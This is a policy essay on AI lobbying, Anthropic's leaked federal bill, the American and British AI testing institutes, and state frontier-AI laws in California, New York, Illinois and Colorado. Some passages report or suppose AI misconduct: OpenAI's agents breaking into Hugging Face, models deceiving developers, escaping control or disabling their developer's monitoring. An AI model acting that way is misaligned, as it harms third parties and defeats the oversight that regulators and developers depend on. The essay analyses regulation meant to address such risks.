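Direct lobbying costs much less than a campaign. In filings with Congress, OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Over the same years, Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 and then to about $3 million. Leading the Future spent more against one House candidate than the two companies together spent on a full year of lobbying. Meta, which has many other interests in Washington, spent about $26 million in 2025.

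Lobbying appears to have weakened New York's RAISE Act. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and reduce its penalties, which brought it closer to California's law. Transformer reports that she did so apparently at the urging of Silicon Valley figures. Leading the Future then supported the final law, but spent $8 million against Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version. The law had already been weakened before the primary began, and this spending did not weaken it further.

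Spending totals miss much of this influence. When technology executives telephoned Trump shortly before he cancelled his AI order in May, the calls cost them almost nothing, and a quarterly total would not reveal them. A better guide is research on regulatory capture, which happens when policy serves the industry it is supposed to control at the public's expense. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies might achieve this. The experts most often named six channels:

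- **Agenda-setting (15 interviews):** companies influence which problems and solutions officials consider.
- **Advocacy (13):** they lobby and campaign for particular policies.
- **Academic capture (10):** their funding affects what researchers study and say.
- **Information management (9):** they control what officials can find out about their products.
- **Cultural capture through status (7):** officials defer to them because of their prestige.
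- **Media capture (7):** they influence how journalists cover AI.

The numbers count the experts who raised each channel and don't measure its power, and the interviews took place before either super PAC network existed. Still, the ranking fits later events fairly well. Campaign money falls mostly under the second channel, and its results there were poor. Information management has been harder for governments to overcome. Britain's testers, for example, had to examine models on the companies' own servers, and in June 2026 outsiders had only Anthropic's account of how serious the flaw in Fable was.

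The experts worried about three outcomes: no regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that stresses some goals over others. A company can cause the last two while publicly asking for rules. Wei and colleagues recommend building more technical expertise within government and civil society, funding research independently, and tightening rules on transparency and ethics. These measures would help officials judge a company's proposal whether or not they trust the company.

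### Why do companies ask for rules?

OpenAI's position changed quickly in 2026. Politico reported that by June it supported mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models. Carson said that pressure from his network had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. In September, a day after Jacob Coxon's warning, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements.

Competition gives even a company that is sincere about safety a reason to want a law. If OpenAI delayed a model for six months of testing while its rivals did not, it could lose customers and investors without making the world much safer. A rule that binds every developer removes that disadvantage. Matt Clifford made a similar argument to British MPs in 2023.

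The Trump administration's interventions gave companies a more immediate reason. Some of the industry's billionaires had donated to Trump because they feared Biden's safety policies. But according to Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, executives at frontier companies told Politico in June that they found the administration's improvised controls more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. A company cannot plan a launch around an unexplained letter that arrives on a Friday evening, the way it can around a published test with a deadline, even a demanding one.

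A federal law could also free companies from stricter state laws, and the first company to propose detailed wording has a good chance of influencing the final version. Expensive requirements may burden small competitors more than large ones, an old complaint about regulation, but that depends on how legislators write the law. The FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $5 billion, so it would do little to protect those companies from smaller rivals.

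These motives can coexist in the same company, or even the same person. When Altman called for regulation in 2023 and later lobbied against a minor safety provision, he may have believed in regulation and disliked that provision, or he may have supported regulation only while it was hypothetical. Public statements alone cannot show which, because he would have said the same thing in either case, so the legal text a company proposes is more informative.

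### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had been circulating such a text confidentially in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes its most disputed terms:

- Outside evaluators of AI models would not need a government licence.
- The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
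- The bill would override some state laws.

Safety advocates objected that Anthropic's leaked AI bill was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, writes that Anthropic, long seen as the safety-minded AI company, "found itself on the defensive". Anthropic replied that the bill's language on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite that language.

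The first two terms differ from those in the FRONTIER Act, which would use licensed evaluators and allow emergency suspensions that developers could appeal only afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, a developer might choose a lenient evaluator, and officials would need a judge's approval and evidence of imminent danger before acting. The developer would hold much of that evidence. If a model could spread or cause harm within days, even a quick court case might take too long.

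Anthropic's defenders can reasonably argue that, after the government's unexplained order against the company's models in June, any developer might want a judge to review such decisions. A more modest bill might also attract Republican votes that a stricter one would lose. Anthropic's wider record somewhat supports this defense. The company cautiously backed an amended version of California's SB 1047, later endorsed other state safety laws, and funded a group that campaigns against freezing state laws without adequate federal safeguards.

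That last gift makes the preemption clause hard to explain as a simple tactical concession. Anthropic was publicly funding the defence of state laws while privately circulating a bill to override some of them. Carson's view that a comprehensive federal law could justify preemption would reconcile the two positions only if the federal law were strong, and advocates' main complaint was that this bill was weak. The secrecy also mattered, because legislators might have adopted wording that the company later admitted was faulty if Politico had not published the text.

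The evidence is consistent with Anthropic wanting some binding rules and preferring ones it could easily follow. It does not support the claim that Anthropic's concern about catastrophe is a pretence, because a company that wanted no regulation could have joined Leading the Future or stayed quiet. But sincerity is a poor reason to let a developer write its own law, because a company that believes it is careful will tend to see strict outside checks on itself as unnecessary, even though the law would apply equally to less careful competitors.

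## Which gains survive a change of government?

A later government can cancel, weaken or stop funding an AI rule, whoever wrote it. The ruling party changed in Britain in July 2024 and in the United States in January 2025, which tested how well AI policies from 2023 would last. Whether a policy survives depends partly on its legal form. The table shows how this usually works in the United States.

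| Form of policy | What a successor must do to end it | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Sign another order | Biden's Executive Order 14110 |
| Voluntary agreement | Let it lapse or renegotiate it | Companies' agreements to let officials test models |
| Agency with no founding statute | Rename, redirect or close it by internal decision | The testing centre in the Commerce Department |
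| Funded programme | Persuade Congress to cut the money, or redirect money that Congress did not earmark | The National AI Research Resource |
| Regulation | Usually propose a repeal, take public comments and give reasons a court will accept | Commerce's rule on reporting by developers, never finished |
| Law | Persuade Congress to repeal it | None yet on frontier AI |

A statute protects a policy less in Britain than in the United States, because a British government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually repeal a law about as easily as pass one. Even in the United States, officials can neglect a law they dislike, and Congress can refuse to fund it.

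A policy's legal form affects how hard it is to repeal, but its survival also depends on whether the next government wants to repeal it. In 2025, Trump revoked a binding executive order on his first day in office, while voluntary agreements and an institute created without legislation continued.

### What ended with Biden's order?

Trump revoked Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025, in an order that cancelled 78 of Biden's directives. Three days later he signed another, directing agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's AI order and to suspend or rescind whatever hindered AI development. He needed the second order because agencies had already turned much of Biden's into rules, guidance and programmes. In October 2024 Biden's White House said agencies had completed more than 100 of the AI order's tasks on time.

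| Part of the order | Done before the repeal | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Developers report training runs and safety tests | Commerce collected some reports and proposed a permanent rule | The duty ended, with the rule unfinished |
| Cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers | Commerce proposed a rule | The rule was unfinished at the repeal |
| Guidance on testing and managing AI risks | The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it | It remained available for voluntary use |
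| Safeguards for federal agencies' own use of AI | The White House issued rules, and agencies appointed chief AI officers | Trump's budget office replaced the rules in April 2025 but kept the officers |
| Shared computing power and data for researchers | A pilot opened in January 2024 | The pilot continued |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | The White House issued a framework for federally funded buyers | Trump ordered a revision or replacement in May 2025 |
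| Protection of civil rights, consumers and workers | Agencies wrote reports and guidance | The instructions ended, but older laws still applied |

The reporting duty mattered most for catastrophic risk, and it was among the least durable parts. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold the FRONTIER Act's sponsors later chose. In September 2024 Commerce proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers, but it did not finish the regulation before Biden's term ended. A finished regulation might have lasted only a little longer, since Trump's officials abandoned Biden's completed rule on exports of chips and model weights within four months of taking office.

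Completed work lasted better. Trump could stop NIST from writing more guidance of the same kind, but companies could keep using what it had published. His administration's AI Action Plan did, however, recommend deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's main framework for managing AI risk (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*).

The research resource did best because it offered scientists and students something they wanted and imposed nothing on companies. In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 for a bill to make it permanent, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Another bill, summarised by BillTrack50, would write into law three surviving parts of Biden's policy: the research resource, a council of chief AI officers and the government's testing centre.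 Legislators from both parties were therefore willing to keep the parts that gave researchers and agencies new resources. No bill restored only the order's compulsory reporting, although the FRONTIER Act would go further.

### One American testing centre, three names

The US AI Safety Institute survived the repeal of Biden's order because the order had not created it. Commerce set up the institute inside NIST in November 2023 to do work the order had assigned to the department, so the repeal removed some of its tasks. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let its staff test their models, and these agreements did not depend on the order either.

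The first director of the US AI Safety Institute, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had long been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations".

The centre's mandate changed less than Lutnick's words suggested. The centre would stay in NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers and test whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It would also be the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing, a role Biden had given the institute in an October 2024 national security memorandum. Lutnick added two tasks that suited the new administration: studying foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses,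 and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

The centre used the first of these to win Republican support. It published critical evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, praised this work in the *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) for helping American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

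#### A year without stable leadership

In April 2026, the month of the Mythos alarm, the administration hired Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the centre. He started on a Monday, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday because of his time at Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report relayed in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always meant Fall's appointment to be temporary and expected to name a successor within weeks. In November, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was still filling in.

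Fall oversaw one expansion, the May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that these built on the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which the centre had renegotiated to match Trump's priorities. So companies were still willing to cooperate more than a year after Biden's order ended.

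The centre then lost part of its role. Trump's June order gave the job of designing classified cyber tests to the Treasury and two security agencies. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told the centre to stop publishing its findings. Budd wrote to two of Trump's advisers on 26 June, asking them to let the centre keep publishing "to the extent possible". He agreed that the National Security Agency should help with testing, but argued that outside researchers and companies needed the centre's results too.

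In September Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the order was still causing confusion in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that does not refer to safety or security.

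#### Who do its staff answer to?

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information. A White House official told The Information about coordination problems.

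Two former officials gave a similar account to the Associated Press, in an article published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). They said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared political appointees could alter or suppress inconvenient findings about technology companies. Others thought the move might bring the centre more attention and money.

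An official who works near the president has a better chance of getting a warning to him, as Wiles and Bessent did with Mythos. But informal supervision leaves few records, and the centre no longer publishes its results, so neither Congress nor the public can tell whether anyone has altered them. Nobody has produced an example of this so far.

Lack of money has been the centre's most constant weakness. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News. A trade association quoted by the Office of Senator Young says the British institute has ten times the centre's money and staff. Few people in Washington openly defend this level of funding. Kratsios told a House hearing that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026), and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

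### Britain kept its institute but not its promised law

Labour kept Sunak's AI Safety Institute when it took office in July 2024. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. They said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kraus calls this a retreat from a 2023 pledge to study bias and misinformation. The institute kept its work on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, and gained a team to study criminal uses of AI.

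The institute has since survived a second change of prime minister, from Keir Starmer to Andy Burnham. In November 2026 its directors briefed Burnham on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They told him that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Henry de Zoete had been Sunak's AI adviser in 2023, so a Labour prime minister was taking advice from someone who had helped shape the Conservative policy.

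Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter. The same day, he announced that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the latest budget put £500 million into frontier AI testing and cyber defence, on top of £200 million from an earlier spending review. That money also has to protect schools, hospitals and councils, so the figures do not show how much the institute will get.

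The White House stopped the American testers from publishing, while Burnham put a warning from the British testers at the centre of his policy. Neither body was established by law, so the difference must have another cause. British ministers of both parties had described their institute as a national achievement, and it began with enough money to recruit a large research staff. Starmer and Burnham also had no quarrel with its founders comparable to Trump's with Biden over "censorship".

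#### What happened to the frontier AI bill?

Labour promised "binding regulation" of the few companies that develop the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto. That July, the government repeated the aim in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for new laws, but did not name a bill. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate the following year to make the companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. The government then kept postponing the bill. Kraus notes that it published a plan for AI's economic opportunities in the meantime.

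By October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was arguing against a law, saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the necessary power and data centres and because copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer who specialises in AI, said this overstated the law. Developers risk being sued if they copy protected works without permission, but they may train any model they like if they buy licences. Copyright law also doesn't stop British companies and public bodies from using dangerous models trained abroad.

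A month later a cross-party committee of MPs came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute but stresses that it is "not a regulator". Companies can refuse to give it a model before release, keep an incident secret or ignore its findings. The MPs list ten gaps in British law, including:

- no legal right for officials to examine a model
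- no duty on developers to report incidents
- no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment
- no rules for models that a company is using only internally
- too little protection for whistleblowers.

In his announcement, Burnham promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill but did not mention a frontier AI bill. The cyber bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. That may limit the damage from AI-assisted hacking, but the bill puts no duties on the companies that build the models.

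In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a more practical reason for holding back. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the BBC one country could not pass such a law alone, and that the law could cut Britain off from the newest models. This is a reasonable worry about a law that would hold up every release until British officials approved it, but a weaker objection to incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which would put little burden on developers. It also suggests that the voluntary system is fragile, because if companies might withdraw their models over a modest law, officials who rely on the same companies' goodwill have little power to insist on anything.

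Labour has had a large majority in the Commons since 2024, so unlike supporters of a law in Congress, it could have passed a bill without the opposition's votes. It kept the part of Sunak's policy that already had staff and a budget, but did not fulfil its own more ambitious promise in two years under two prime ministers.

### Did calling it security save the testers?

Both governments replaced "safety" in their institutes' names in 2025, and both institutes survived. In the United States the change probably helped. Kraus says that some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a polite name for left-wing social policy, and that Senator Ted Cruz accused an AI policy group of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched Biden-era censorship. Lutnick could tell these critics that he had ended what they objected to, while the centre kept testing for hacking and weapons risks.

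The British institute seems less likely to have needed saving, since Labour had promised to strengthen it before the name changed. Ministers may have renamed it to stay close to the new American administration, or to explain more clearly what the testers did. Narayan was still using the language of security in October 2026, when he called frontier AI "a question of national security", but also one of "democratic power" (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*). There are only two cases, and no similar American body kept its old name, so nobody can measure how much the wording contributed.

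In Britain the institute stopped working on bias and free speech, which matter to people who worry about present harms. It kept studying loss of control, so its work on catastrophic risk survived almost intact. In the United States Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That list omits models escaping human control, although "such as" leaves staff some room to study it. Since the summer's break-ins, they could also argue that the risk was now demonstrable.

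Secrecy was the larger drawback in the United States. Once officials see a model mainly as a potential weapon, they have good reasons to classify the tests and give them to an intelligence agency. Publishing exactly how a model breaks into a bank could help criminals. But the same reasoning can keep evidence from legislators who must decide whether to regulate, and it makes a civilian centre look unnecessary. So the security argument that helped CAISI through 2025 gave the White House a reason to take over its work in 2026.

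### What did survival depend on?

The testers' skills protected them in both countries, because few other officials could do the work. The British committee credits the institute's success to its access to talent and companies' voluntary cooperation, and wants the government to protect both. The American centre has found talent harder to secure. Most people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a company that builds them, and Burns lost his job because he had. An administration that rejects everyone with ties to a company it dislikes will have few experts to choose from.

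Officials had a reason to keep the centre because it was useful to the security agencies, but these agencies can also take over its functions. Companies are a steadier source of support. They get advice from testers who understand classified threats, and they can tell customers that the government has examined their models. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their agreements after January 2025, when no order required them to report anything. But cooperation has been less clearly voluntary since June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic's models off the market. A company might now cooperate partly to avoid similar treatment, and could stop under a president who would not punish it.

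None of these supports guarantees the centre's independence. That would take a law, and legislators have been trying to write one for more than two years:

- A Senate committee approved a version by voice vote in 2024, and senators from both parties introduced it again in February 2026, MeriTalk reports.
- In June 2026, a draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill would have authorised $100 million a year for three years, ten times the current budget, according to FedScoop.
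- That month the House Science Committee approved a separate bill to establish the centre in law. Its Republican chairman thought even the larger sums that members proposed might be too small, as Babin, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, told colleagues.

None of these had become law by early December, and the sponsors had not yet settled the details. Obernolte told the committee that it was "not possible right now" to know how much money the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

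A statute would stop a commerce secretary from closing the centre on their own, but it would not by itself prevent most of what happened in 2026. When Congress authorises $100 million, it must still provide the money in a separate spending law. A president could leave the director's post empty, or keep test results secret, unless the law required otherwise. To protect the centre's work as well as its existence, Congress would have to specify who appoints the director, whom the staff report to and which findings they must publish.

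## Why have US states passed laws that Congress has not?

While Congress failed to give even the federal testing centre a legal basis, three states enacted laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models: California in September 2025, New York that December and Illinois in July 2026. State legislators had some advantages over Congress. Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in all three states, and a simple majority could pass an ordinary bill. State legislators also did not have to decide whether to override other governments' AI safety laws, the question that has repeatedly divided Congress. But party control cannot be the whole explanation, because the Illinois House passed its bill 110–0, according to NBC News figures relayed by the blog Anintent. The laws were also modest by the time they passed, and California's legislators succeeded only after a stronger bill had failed.

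### How a veto led to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the stronger bill, SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or comparable damage, build in a way to shut the model down completely, and hire an outside auditor every year. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) calls this unusual.

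Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. Newsom then asked a group of experts to produce such an analysis. They published their final report in June 2025, and Wiener rewrote SB 53, a new bill, to carry out its recommendations.

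SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that pass the same computing threshold and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, follow it, and release a report with each new model. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger. But it sets no standard for how safe a model must be, so a company that publishes a weak framework and follows it has probably complied.

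Wiener accepted many cuts to get this far. An analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists them, including these:

- The bill lost its requirement for independent audits from 2030.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The revenue threshold for the heaviest duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
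- Some kinds of incident now counted only if they actually harmed someone.

Three advocacy groups, including Encode, sponsored the bill. Anthropic and labour groups supported it. Two industry associations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce said it would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it further.

The veto of SB 1047 helped SB 53. Wiener could reuse the earlier bill's computing threshold, whistleblower protections and plan for a public computing cluster. He also knew which duties companies would fight hardest, and he left out the shutdown switch and the general duty of care. The experts' report met Newsom's demand for evidence, which would have made a second veto awkward to explain. However, Newsom had complained in 2024 that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, and SB 53 does the same. The most important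 concession was probably that the state would ask companies to describe their precautions without judging whether they were sufficient.

### What the cuts cost

The first serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Pho reports that OpenAI disclosed this voluntarily and that the state said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold. Under the final text, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone. A cyberattack that a model carries out without human oversight counts only if it causes a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An incident in which a model deceives its developer can count without causing harm, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

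Wiener says Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. It would have given developers 72 hours to report a model's unrequested behaviour if that behaviour demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have disputed whether the attack met that test, but its case would have been much harder to make.

This gap led OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, to ask California in August to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It was the first major laboratory to ask for changes. OpenAI wanted developers to watch only for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face attack but might miss a model that disabled its own developer's monitoring.

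In September Newsom signed two more bills, which restored some of the outside scrutiny that Wiener had given up. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models by January 2028. AB 1405 requires a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. IAPP notes that neither includes the kill switch from SB 1047.

### New York and Illinois borrow the text

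New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. California then enacted a weaker law, SB 53, which Governor Hochul used as the model for her amendments when she decided in December whether to sign the RAISE Act. Her amendments removed the ban on release, cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million and adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the amended bill. Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor, had wanted the stronger version, and the industry network Leading the Future later spent millions opposing his campaign for Congress.

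Illinois legislators started from both laws. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen's bill, SB 315, requires frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and adds an annual independent audit of large developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's comparison, calls the audit the most significant difference among the three laws. It also explains that developers must regularly summarise employees' reports for their directors. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill, while trade groups warned about liability and the effect on open-source developers, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*.

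The table compares the bill that failed with the three that became law. New York's start date comes from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois reporting deadlines come from Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
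| Outcome | Vetoed, September 2024 | Signed, September 2025 | Signed, December 2025 | Signed, July 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours in imminent danger |
| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | None | Yes |
| Shutdown switch | Yes | None | None | None |
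| Takes effect | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

The audit required by Illinois checks only whether a developer has complied with the law and its own policies, so an auditor could approve a company that faithfully follows an inadequate plan. Developers can redact the published report. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Public embarrassment may deter a company with billions in revenue more than the fine would.

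Borrowing from earlier laws made each bill easier to pass. Legislators in Illinois could tell doubters that the companies already followed similar rules in California, and they could copy tested wording. But they voted in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack exposed the gap in SB 53, so they could not learn from the attack.

These laws reach well beyond the states that passed them. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that they apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, which includes practically every major developer. Only a handful of models now exceed the computing threshold, but the paper cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows SB 53's, with nearly the same thresholds and the same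 three ways a catastrophe could happen.

### Who stopped the attempts to block state laws?

Opponents of state regulation have repeatedly tried to get the federal government to override it. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules into a large budget bill. Forty attorneys general from both parties objected, as did many Republican governors. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year compromise with Ted Cruz, then abandoned it because she feared it would leave children and musicians unprotected. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates support for state laws, because Cruz and others who favored overriding them voted for removal once the deal had collapsed.

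Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November Republican leaders were circulating new preemption language and considering adding it to the annual defence bill. Thirty-six attorneys general signed a letter opposing it. The California Attorney General's Office lists signatories from Idaho, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah alongside those from New York and Massachusetts. Negotiators left preemption out of the defence bill's compromise text.

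President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an executive order on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and told the Commerce Department to list those laws. He also threatened to withhold some federal grants, including broadband grants, from states that kept them. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the order's effect depended on winning in court or cutting off funds.

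Trump's attempt to block state AI regulations did not much deter states. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) cites Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum as saying that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than the year before. Edly-Allen said, "I don’t know if you’ve met Illinois, but we’re pretty independent." The same article says that by mid-June the White House had given no sign that it would sue a state over its AI law or withhold money. The article overlooks the Justice Department's part in a suit against Colorado that spring, but no comparable federal suit followed against California, New York or Illinois over their frontier AI laws.

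The administration also asked Congress for a national framework to replace state rules it disliked. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have frozen state laws about AI development for three years. In return, it offered safety advocates mandatory twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labour unions and consumer advocates attacked the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group also thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Preemption remained an obstacle when senators began negotiating in September.

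These defeats had different causes, but the opponents overlapped. Democrats who wanted strict rules could side with Republican state officials who wanted to protect their own authority, and with campaigners who cared mainly about children. They could oppose preemption without agreeing on what an AI law should contain, but passing a federal law would require that agreement. This helps explain why Congress has repeatedly rejected preemption and still enacted nothing in its place.

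### What have the courts decided?

Elon Musk's company xAI has brought the most prominent suits against state AI laws. In December 2025 it challenged a California law, AB 2013, that requires companies to describe the data they used to train generative AI. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). On 9 April 2026 it sued Colorado, claiming that the state's AI Act violated the Constitution, according to Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta*. The Justice Department joined the case, and a federal court stayed enforcement of the act that month.

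Neither suit is about catastrophic risk, but the California case could affect SB 53, which also relies on disclosure. If judges decide that a state cannot make AI companies publish details of their work, developers could use the ruling to challenge SB 53's requirement to publish safety frameworks. SB 53 does let companies redact trade secrets, which protects it better than the data law on that point. The stay in Colorado did not settle whether states may regulate AI, and legislators replaced the law a month later.

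### Why did Colorado retreat?

States can also retreat from AI laws they have passed, as Colorado did with its AI Act. Legislators approved the act in May 2024 and set it to take effect in February 2026. It aimed to stop AI from discriminating in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. Companies that built or used AI for these decisions would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, manage the systems' risks and assess their impact every year.

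Criticism began at once, and the legislature held a special session in August 2025 to revise the law. Members could not agree on changes, so they delayed the law to 30 June 2026, HR Dive reported. The xAI suit and the stay followed. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, which is due to take effect in January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

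The replacement drops the duty of care and the requirement that companies assess impacts every year. When an automated system contributes to an important decision against them, people still have the right to correct inaccurate personal data and, in some cases, to ask a human to reconsider. EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many of the industries most likely to use these systems are exempt and that individuals cannot sue.

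California's SB 53 imposes its main duties on a few very rich developers, while Colorado's Act would have burdened employers, lenders and other local businesses that used AI. This difference seems important because a legislator can dismiss complaints from Silicon Valley more easily than complaints from employers in the district. Byte Back (2026) lists the burdens on these businesses, the Act's broad scope and uncertainty about how to comply as the main criticisms of the Act.

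Governor Polis of Colorado supported the ten-year federal moratorium that 40 attorneys general opposed. Governor Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 but then commissioned the research that helped SB 53 succeed.

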